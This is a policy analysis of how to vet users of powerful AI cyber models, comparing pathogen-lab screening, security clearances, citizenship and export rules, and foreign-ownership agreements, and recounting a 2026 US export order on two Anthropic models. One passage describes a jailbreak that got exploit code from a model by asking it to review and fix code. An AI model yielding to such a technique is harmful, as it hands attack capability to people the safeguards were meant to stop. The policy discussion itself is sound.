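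The rules set no deadline for the FBI's check. Staff apply to renew within the 90 days before their approval expires, which suggests that the check normally takes less than three months. The laboratory can ask for a faster check for good cause, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent researcher. Staff cannot access the pathogens while they wait, whereas most people in federal vetting can start work before a final decision. An approval lasts up to three years, and during that time the FBI receives notice of any arrest through Rap Back.

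People can appeal within 180 days but remain barred while they do, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The program reported that four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. Perhaps the FBI makes few mistakes, or perhaps fixed rules leave few grounds for appeal.

### What the results show

The programme refuses very few people. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying mental health finding. None was restricted for links to terrorism. Between 2003 and July 2024 the FBI completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about one in 177.

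These figures can't show whether the screening prevents attacks. Terrorists probably seldom apply for jobs in registered laboratories, and some may stay away because of the fingerprinting. The programme also does much more than screen people. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and had 230 registered laboratories and other organisations at the end of that year. Laboratories must log who enters the areas where they keep the pathogens, and escort anyone without approval.

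### Would it work for AI users?

If Congress passed a similar law for the strongest cyber models, a testing firm would name the staff who needed access, the FBI would check them, and the AI company would receive a yes or no. The FBI's records would be far better than a commercial report's, and the AI company would have no file of arrests and diagnoses for a thief to steal.

Fingerprints would also help detect stolen identities. A criminal who applied under a real researcher's name would be found out if police had taken his prints before, but a first offender would not, because the FBI would have nothing to match.

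The list of disqualifiers would need rewriting. The FBI restricts people who have used marijuana in the past year, even in states that allow it, though marijuana use has nothing to do with breaking into computers. The list also leaves no room for judgement. The student and the Marine who broke into wireless networks would both pass, because neither seems to have faced charges. The researcher with the school break-in would fail permanently if a court had convicted her as an adult of an offence punishable by more than a year in prison, whatever her actual sentence. A better list would concentrate on computer crime, fraud and extortion, and allow exceptions for old offences.

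Many users could not apply because applicants must be physically in the United States, and a tester in Warsaw or Nairobi could not be expected to travel there for a software licence. Even if the FBI accepted fingerprints from abroad, it would have little information about someone who had never visited the country, so allied governments would have to run their own checks. Independent researchers would need a substitute for the Responsible Official because they have no employer to vouch for their need for access.

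The number of users is a smaller obstacle than it looks. When the pathogen programme began, the FBI could process about 1,200 applications a month. At that rate, checking 100,000 AI users would take almost seven years, but checking the 10,000 with the most dangerous access would take just over eight months. A narrower check is faster. Until 2023, the Department of Homeland Security compared the names of chemical plant staff with the government's terrorist watchlist, averaging 9,000 names a month (about 108,000 a year), according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. The checks flagged just over ten people in all.

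Gun shops are a closer comparison in one respect, because they screen customers. A licensed American dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI or a state agency and learns whether the sale may proceed, without seeing the buyer's record. Most answers come within minutes. If the FBI hasn't decided after three business days, federal law generally lets the dealer go ahead. An AI company should not copy that rule for a model that can hack into hospital computer systems.

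A government check could also end. The chemical plant scheme ended in July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority lapse. Companies can't search the watchlist themselves, and officials and industry representatives told GAO that losing the checks was the most serious challenge since the wider security programme ended. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) recommended that the department offer voluntary vetting again, but the department disagreed. An AI company that relied on FBI checks would need a plan in case they ended.

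A government that decides who may use a private product gains considerable power over the company and its customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers for AI models, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have when they are refused access. The pathogen programme does fairly well on these questions, since its criteria are in a statute, its appeals process is in regulations, and it publishes its refusals each year. The AI companies publish their criteria but don't appear to publish how many people they refuse or why.

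### Proposals in 2026

No public proposal in 2026 seems to call for the government to screen AI companies' customers. The nearest official step, a presidential memorandum in June 2026, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, and listed help with vetting staff among the options. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence findings to itself and give the companies only a recommendation on access, much as the FBI does for laboratories. It also suggests that Congress could override California's disclosure rules for a small set of sensitive jobs.

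Extending this to customers would be harder to justify. Laboratory staff with access to anthrax are comparable to a few hundred engineers who can copy a model's files, but not to tens of thousands of security researchers, many of whom would object to an FBI search before using a commercial tool. The case for extending it is strongest for the top tiers, where Anthropic already involves the US government in its reviews of Specialized Access.

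*The Frontier Act* (2026), a July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses catastrophic risks from AI developers' models. These include help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available and that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such a law might push companies to check users more carefully without giving them better records to check.

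Another House bill would require AI companies to give developers of critical open-source software access to models that find and fix vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many of these developers are volunteers with no employer to vouch for them. If the bill became law, a company might have to give access to a developer who failed its vetting, unless Congress also specified which findings would justify a refusal.

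## Should access depend on citizenship?

Only American citizens can hold an American security clearance. In June 2026 the US government applied a similar rule to two AI models, and their maker, Anthropic, switched them off for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were American.

### The clearance rule and its exceptions

Executive Order 12968 limits eligibility for clearances to citizens, which excludes permanent residents, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. A foreigner whose skills the government badly needs may instead get a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* distinguishes from a clearance. It allows access up to the Secret level for a single programme or project, and ends when that work ends. If the holder sees classified information from outside the project, officials treat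 that information as compromised. The holder also can't see classified information that another government has shared with the United States unless that government consents in writing.

The government grants these authorisations only when a defence project urgently needs an unusual skill and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is available, according to ATO Pathways, a website on security compliance. Nobody gets interim access. The employer must first obtain an export licence or a written decision from a disclosure official. DCSA then requires a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret, although the person will see nothing above Secret. At current basic prices, that costs about thirteen times as much as the investigation for a citizen's Secret clearance.

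A second citizenship doesn't by itself disqualify an American from holding a clearance. Adjudicators consider it under Guideline C, foreign preference, where they look for conduct that conflicts with American interests or an attempt to hide the foreign tie. Concealing a foreign passport also raises a concern under Guideline E, personal conduct.

Britain relies more on residence. Foreign nationality doesn't automatically rule out an applicant, although some sensitive posts are open only to British citizens. Vetters expect applicants to have lived in the country long enough to leave a record they can check, and higher clearances require a longer record.

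The British approach would suit an AI company better, because it depends on whether anyone can verify the applicant's history. A company with customers worldwide could ask whether a tester in Warsaw has a business registration, past employers and professional accreditation that its staff can confirm from abroad. But such a rule would put honest people from countries with poor public records at a disadvantage.

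### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

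In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a citizen, lawful permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee. The clearance rule excludes more people, since permanent residents can't hold a clearance but aren't foreign persons. The order also applied inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic's foreign staff therefore lost access too.

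Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Asking users for their passports would have solved only part of the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers build the models into their own tools and automated agents. A request may therefore come from software acting for an employee unknown to Anthropic.

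The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. By the company's account, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

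In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere.

On 26 June Lutnick partly reversed the order. For Mythos 5 only, he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

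He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Mythos 5 was back in use at some US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including those abroad.

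The exemption of 26 June made access depend on a user's employer instead of their nationality. A French engineer at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, but in practice an American at an unlisted firm could not. The government had apparently decided within two weeks that a trusted organisation could take responsibility for its foreign staff.

### Did the government have the power?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department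 place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a separate regulation, lets it require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Some lawyers thought the order was defensible. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian technology with military uses that they exist to govern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

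The order's legal basis is open to substantial doubt, however. The military intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Harvard Law Review called this odd and noted that Lutnick had not explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on military intelligence grounds.

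It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The model's files stay on American servers, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and industry has relied on that advice since. A bill before Congress would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubt the bureau already can.

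Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

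No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its legal software with Fable 5, sued the government in June (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It employed developers in Canada and argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another company a similar letter. Kessler told the committee that AI companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal".

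### What a passport shows about a user

One argument for a citizenship rule is that the threat of prosecution does little to deter foreigners, such as ransomware operators, in countries that will not extradite them. But the ability to prosecute someone depends more on where they live than on their citizenship. American police would find it harder to arrest an American who had moved to Moscow than a Russian living in Boston. Britain and Japan both prosecute hackers and have extradition treaties with the United States, so people living there can also face prosecution.

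A better argument for considering citizenship is that governments have power over their own nationals. A security service can threaten a citizen's relatives, property or right to return home, and some countries' laws oblige citizens to help with intelligence work. Moving abroad reduces this pressure but does not end it, and checking the person's own conduct would not reveal it.

A citizenship rule also has the advantage of simplicity. Reviewers can check nationality on a passport in seconds (though not on most driving licences), whereas judging a person's loyalties takes an investigation. The rule could therefore work for a few thousand approved users, even though Anthropic could not apply one overnight to a model with hundreds of millions of users.

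R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as when inspectors track machines by serial number. A hosted model also has a chokepoint, since Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours, but the company had no way to tell at that point which users were foreign.

However, many defenders are foreign, and Americans also benefit when foreign partners repair widely used software. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June came from 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a list of the countries where its approved users live, so outsiders can't easily tell which countries' defenders are missing.

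American firms appear to depend heavily on people from abroad, judging by figures for the neighbouring field of AI research. Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated elsewhere, according to research that Just Security cites. Many of them presumably have citizenship or permanent residence by now, so a rule against foreign persons would exclude a smaller share. Of the researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent took their first degree in China, and 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. The proportions may differ among security researchers, but even a small American firm can depend on people across a border, as Legion does on its Canadian developers.

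Excluding foreigners may also give them reason to seek alternatives. RUSI argues that the June order showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and strengthened the case for Europe to build its own. Other countries may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which no American company can monitor or switch off.

Requiring citizenship has not kept spies and leakers out of the clearance system. Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were all American citizens. These cases are weak evidence that foreigners would have been just as loyal, because the system clears too few of them to compare the two groups. But they do show that citizenship can't replace monitoring.

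Nationality is even less useful for identifying criminals, who want money and can work from anywhere. Suppose that 60,000 of the imaginary AI company's 100,000 applicants are foreign, including 40 of the 50 attackers. A citizens-only rule would stop those 40 if none of them applied with a stolen American identity, but it would also turn away 59,960 innocent people. The sensitive screening test considered earlier caught the same number of attackers while flagging about 16,000 innocent people, roughly a quarter as many.

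### Screening for contacts

Arms-export rules offer a middle course. Under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, nationality alone doesn't bar a person from defence technology. A company can make certain transfers to its employees if they hold a clearance from the host government, or if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. According to Just Security, these include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, lasting business or financial ties, and other conduct suggesting that the person might pass the technology on.

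Applied to AI users, the two approaches would often disagree, as four imaginary applicants show.

| Applicant | Citizens only | Screening for contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian tester in Ottawa with no ties to the listed countries | Refuse | Approve |
| German researcher who left Iran at four and has never returned | Refuse | Approve |
| American consultant who works in Moscow every month for a state-owned bank | Approve | Look more closely |
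| Criminal using a real American's identity | Approve | Approve |

The one public concern about a particular partner also supports checking foreign contacts. Semafor reported that American officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider. South Korea is an American ally, so a ban on nationals of hostile countries would not have excluded the provider. But the concern was about the company's ties, which checks on individual employees might not reveal.

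An AI company would struggle to do this screening itself because it would have only the applicant's word about foreign travel. An employer knows about business trips and second jobs, though not family visits, so an organisation applying for access could screen its own staff and attest to the result. Freelancers would again have no employer to screen them. Criminals would lie, so the method would mainly identify honest people who had not realised that their contacts made them a target.

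Asking about all continuing contact with foreign nationals would flag many people for no good reason, such as anyone who calls their mother in Shanghai every week. An AI company should be at least as restrained as OPM, which narrowed its questions on foreign contacts. To avoid violating section 1981, the company would need to ask every applicant in a tier the same questions. Asking about relationships with foreign governments or their agencies would be more useful and less intrusive than asking about relatives.

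An article in Just Security about AI companies' employees suggests matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most staff would need only a check of immigration status and official lists. Those who work with unreleased models or run cyber evaluations would face a review of their contacts. The few who could copy a model's files or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous vetting afterwards.

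The same grading could work for customers. For Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, confirming identity is probably enough. For Specialized Access, the highest, the company could afford to review each person's contacts because each organisation has so few users. If the review raised concerns, the company could still give the person access for one project, with a list of agreed targets and an end date, much as the government does with a Limited Access Authorization.

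If the government decided that a model or its output was controlled technology, screening would not remove the need for licences. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employer must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. For arms technology, the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals altogether. Just Security suggests that AI companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of work meant to draw weapons information from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use the model for everything else.

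## Can foreign-ownership rules for cleared firms be applied to AI customers?

A citizenship rule applies to each user, but OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest cyber models mainly to organisations. An owner in Beijing can control a security firm that employs only Americans. The clearance system therefore vets the company as well as its staff, and it has standard agreements that block a foreign owner's access to secrets without forcing the owner to sell its shares.

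### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may handle classified work. DCSA makes this finding for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies, and it oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

A company, like a person, can't apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it because they have classified work for it to do. The company's key managers then need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. They include the head of the firm, its security officer and the head of its insider threat programme. Other directors don't need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information.

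The company also completes Standard Form 328 (SF-328), a declaration of its foreign interests. DCSA uses the form to judge whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, direct or indirect, to direct its decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract, even if the foreign interest has not used that power.

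A foreign stake of 5 per cent can be enough to require an agreement with DCSA, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. A lawyer at Holland & Knight (2024) writes that a company must also tell DCSA about a foreign contract that would bring in a substantial part of its revenue, and that foreign debt can require an agreement too. A firm with only American shareholders could therefore be under foreign influence if its largest client is a foreign ministry.

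### Five agreements, from lightest to heaviest

DCSA has five main agreements for companies with foreign owners. The table follows DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| Agreement | When DCSA uses it | Effect on the board | What the owner keeps | Access to classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't appoint a director (for example, a 10 per cent stake) | None | All its rights | No extra limit |
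| Security control agreement | A minority owner can appoint a director (for example, a 25 per cent stake) | Adds outside directors | Its seat and its say in the business | No extra limit |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Three outside directors, against one or two for the owner | Its seats and its say, while the outside directors monitor decisions | Top Secret and some other material may need special approval |
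| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | Three proxy holders join the board and choose its other members | A veto over a few major matters, such as a merger or bankruptcy | No extra limit |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively controls the company | As for a proxy agreement, with trustees | As for a proxy agreement, but the trustees hold legal title | No extra limit |

In a board resolution, the directors identify the foreign shareholder and certify that it will not have access to classified information. According to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, DCSA can use a stronger version, the special board resolution, if a minority owner has some influence over the company's operations but no control.

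A security control agreement requires the company to have at least one outside director, who must be a cleared US citizen with no ties to the owner and have DCSA's approval. Cleared directors form a committee to oversee classified and export-controlled work. The owner's director can still vote on budgets or hiring but cannot see classified information.

A special security agreement works the same way for a company under foreign control, except that outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives on the board. Before such a company can see Top Secret information, compartmented information, encryption material or nuclear weapons data, the contracting agency may have to determine that the release won't harm national security.

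Under a proxy agreement, by contrast, three cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares as they see fit. The company must be able to run as a business without its parent, and the parent's staff can't make routine business visits. In return, the company gets unrestricted access, so a foreign parent has to choose between a say in running its American subsidiary and the most sensitive contracts. A voting trust is almost identical, but also transfers legal title to the shares to the trustees.

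### How well the government enforces the rules

Foreign-ownership agreements are only useful if someone checks that companies follow them. Under its guidance, DCSA should review companies with these agreements, and any site authorised to hold classified material, every 12 months, and all others every 18 months. It can move a review earlier or later according to risk. GAO found that DCSA falls far short of this schedule.

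| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Industrial security staff | Spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 49 | 400 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 412 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 394 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 403 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 479 | $163.2 million |

The numbers were low in the first two years because of the pandemic. In fiscal 2023, 9,611 facilities were due a review, and DCSA completed little more than a third of that number. If about as many were due in 2025, it completed just under half. DCSA hired 76 more people that year and spent 17 per cent more, but completed slightly fewer reviews. More than half of the new staff went to headquarters, partly to check the ownership of other defence contractors. Congress had ordered those checks for many contracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not the contracts involve secrets.

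DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. The true effect of delay may be larger, because DCSA tries to visit the riskiest companies first, so the ones it leaves until later should have fewer problems.

In 2023 DCSA proposed several options for adding staff. The one it preferred would have added 436 people in the field and was meant to find nearly all the violations DCSA expected to exist. By September 2025 the Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had adopted none of the options because it thought DCSA had not supported them with enough data. The office was considering less frequent reviews instead, which would improve DCSA's record but not security.

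The agency also struggles to identify which companies are risky. A national tool scores each facility on 17 indicators, but regional staff work mainly from a spreadsheet that headquarters sends out every two weeks. One staff member described it as "about 50 columns of gobbledygook". The Mid-Atlantic region, which has about 45 per cent of the companies with foreign-ownership concerns, has no good way to look for patterns among them.

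The system is particularly weak at tracking ownership changes. Industry representatives said that DCSA can take a year to approve an update, and that its software accepts only one change from a company at a time. A foreign fund could raise its stake from 30 to 55 per cent and then sell it before the official record showed the increase.

GAO relied heavily on focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, who had an obvious interest in asking for more staff. Its counts of reviews and budgets are firmer evidence. But GAO examined staffing, risk management and software, and did not assess whether the five agreements keep foreign owners away from secrets. The 815 security violations open at some point in fiscal 2025 don't show this either. Contractors reported most of them themselves, and most involved classified information spilling onto an unclassified system, which can happen at a firm with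 no foreign owner.

### The ownership rules that AI and chip companies already follow

Anthropic has had an ownership rule since September 2025. It already refused to sell to users in China, but Chinese companies kept reaching its models through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new terms bar organisations controlled through ownership by a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever they operate. The rule covers organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from such countries, Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported.

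Anthropic's reasoning resembles the government's. Laws in these countries can force a company to hand over data or help the intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad is no better able to refuse. But Anthropic's rule has no equivalent of a proxy agreement, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can't keep its access by transferring its owner's voting rights to independent directors.

The US government now expects chip suppliers to look into ownership as well. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on data centres that rent out computing power, saying it wanted to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by using the chips remotely in another country (BIS, 2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that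 are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

The supplier must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from those places own or control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping, according to the National Law Review (2026). A data centre that starts renting that much power to such a customer after the sale needs permission for the chips it already has. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence, according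 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This rule covers chips, not models. A security firm that sends requests to a hosted model would use far less computing power than that. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether the checks work. Like the June order on Anthropic's models, it may also exceed BIS's powers over remote use, and BIS had supported a bill to extend those powers, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

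Another export rule uses a simple ownership threshold. It would extend the restrictions on companies on two government blacklists to any firm they own at least 50 per cent of. The rule counts indirect stakes and adds together the stakes of several listed companies (Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains the method). BIS published it in September 2025, suspended it that November, and has extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

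### A security firm with a 30 per cent foreign owner

Suppose an American penetration-testing firm applies for access to a restricted cyber model. A Danish investment fund owns 30 per cent of the firm's shares and appoints one of its five directors.

Under the clearance rules, the firm would first need a sponsor with classified work to offer. The fund is a minority owner with a board seat, so DCSA would normally use a security control agreement. The firm would add an outside director, set up the committee and keep the fund's director away from classified work. With those conditions met, it could compete for any classified contract, including Top Secret ones.

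DCSA would consider more than the size of the fund's 30 per cent stake. It would probably want stronger terms if the fund could veto the board's decisions. If hundreds of small investors held the other 70 per cent, the fund might effectively control the firm, which would call for a special security agreement.

A 50 per cent threshold like Anthropic's would allow the firm to be a customer without conditions, even if the fund were Chinese. The two methods also give different results for several other firms.

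| Firm | Clearance rules | 50 per cent threshold for restricted countries |
|---|---|---|
| Danish fund owns 30 per cent and has a board seat | Security control agreement | Approve |
| Chinese fund owns 30 per cent and has a board seat | At least a security control agreement, if DCSA is satisfied with one | Approve |
| Danish company owns 60 per cent | Special security agreement or proxy agreement | Approve |
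| Chinese company owns 60 per cent | One of the heaviest agreements, or no clearance | Refuse |
| No foreign shareholder, but most revenue comes from a foreign ministry | Firm must report it, and may need an agreement | Approve |

The clearance rules protect one country's secrets, so they treat every foreign owner as a potential problem. That makes little sense for an AI company with customers worldwide, because a Danish fund's stake in a Danish security firm is no more worrying than an American fund's stake in an American one. The threshold makes more sense because it singles out certain countries, and it is easy to apply.

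But an ownership threshold is easy to stay under. A Chinese company that wanted access could buy 49 per cent of a security firm, take two board seats and lend it money, which could give it a say in who the firm hired and which clients it took on. Anthropic's terms refer to ownership that subjects a customer to "control", so Anthropic may be able to refuse such a firm even though the Chinese stake is below 50 per cent.

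The AI company should probably approve the application from the firm with the Danish fund and borrow the most useful part of the security control agreement. The fund's director would get no login and would not see the model's output or the list of weaknesses it finds in clients' systems. If the fund came from a country on the restricted list, a board seat should be enough to send the application to a human reviewer, who might reject it or offer the firm a product that returns only repairs for its own code.

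### What a contract can do

A foreign owner can misuse a cleared firm by getting hold of its files. A firm with access to a restricted AI model also has files to protect, since the results of a security test would help an attacker. But the owner could also tell the firm's staff to use the model against a target of the owner's choosing, without seeing any of the requests. None of the five agreements was designed for a hosted model, where the AI company can see the firm's requests and compare them with a list of agreed targets. The AI company may therefore need to rely less on controls over the firm's board than the government does.

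It could impose the lighter agreements by contract, but the heavier ones depend on things only a government has.

| Element | What an AI company could require | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of foreign interests | Owners of 5 per cent or more, directors, large loans and main sources of revenue | Criminal penalties for a false answer, and records to trace hidden owners |
| Board resolution | A signed resolution that the owner gets no login, output or test results | Very little |
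| Security control agreement | An independent director, a committee and a written plan for handling results | Clearance investigations of the director |
| Special security agreement | A majority of independent directors, with some capabilities held back | Cleared directors, and officials to decide what serves national security |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | In principle, the same transfer of votes or shares | Approved proxy holders, and a contract valuable enough to make an owner agree |

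A defence contractor's parent might give up its votes under a proxy agreement because classified contracts are most of the subsidiary's business, but no investor would do so just to let a company use a better chatbot. A penetration-testing firm that expected to lose its clients without the model might accept an independent director, but smaller firms would struggle to find one. One DCSA official described a five-person contractor whose insider threat programme was "we look at each other and that's it". An AI company could reduce the risk from a firm of that size more by limiting its account than by requiring changes to its board.

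Contracts can also include a right to inspect. If DCSA had spent its whole industrial security budget for fiscal 2025 on reviews, each review would have cost about $35,000, and each staff member would have done about ten. At that rate, an AI company that reviewed 200 customers with significant foreign owners every year would spend about $7 million a year and employ about 20 people to do it. This estimate is probably too high, because DCSA's budget also pays for new software and for approving classified computer systems.

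Video reviews would be cheaper, and DCSA plans 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal 2026, up from about 100. But participants in eight of GAO's twelve focus groups thought visits were essential, and one said visits turned up 90 per cent of the problems staff found. An inspector on site can find out that the fund's director has a desk next to the testers, which the firm could keep off camera in a video review.

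The AI company also can't be sure that the firm has named its real owners. It can check public company registers, but not every country has one that shows who is behind a holding company. The method in the new chip rule would help because it puts the burden on the customer, and a firm that won't disclose its owners gets no access. This would exclude some honest firms whose investors insist on confidentiality, and it would not catch an owner who uses a trusted friend as the shareholder on paper.

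An AI company could handle changes of ownership better than DCSA does. It could require a firm to report any new owner above 5 per cent, or any new director, before the change takes effect, and suspend access to restricted capabilities until someone has reviewed the change. The firm would have good reason to report promptly if its contract made an unreported change grounds for closing the account.

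## Would losing AI access deter misuse as losing a clearance does?

An AI company's heaviest penalty is usually closing a customer's account. A clearance holder who misuses access can lose a career and go to prison, so the threat that helps keep cleared people honest may be far weaker for AI users.

### What each stands to lose

People who lose a clearance usually lose their job, because the post requires one. An agency may suspend a federal employee indefinitely without pay while the case continues, according to Federal News Network's *Cleared & Compensated*. Losing a clearance also hurts later job prospects. A contractor's employee who loses a case at the hearings office generally has to wait a year before applying for a clearance again, and clearance forms ask about earlier denials and revocations.

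Cleared work also pays well. In a survey for ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), people with a Pentagon Secret clearance reported average total pay of $107,439 in 2025, and those with Top Secret reported $126,839. The difference partly reflects experience, and neither figure shows what the same people would earn without a clearance. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* points out that federal wage data doesn't isolate the premium. IBM's *Working in the security clearance world* puts it at 15 to 25 per cent for Top Secret, apparently without citing a source. By that estimate, the clearance would account for roughly $17,000 to $25,000 of the average Top Secret pay in the survey.

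The worst offenders also go to prison, as Teixeira and Rahman did. Lying on the questionnaire can lead to prison as well. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each count of unlawfully keeping or passing on defence secrets.

A banned AI user mostly loses a tool. People whose personal accounts Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A user who breaks into someone's network may also go to prison under computer crime law, but that risk exists with or without an AI account. The company can increase the risk by reporting the user to the police if it knows who the user is.

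### When the loss outweighs the gain

In a simple model from the economics of crime, an offender weighs losses against gains. The threat of punishment deters misuse when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss that follows and *G* is the gain.

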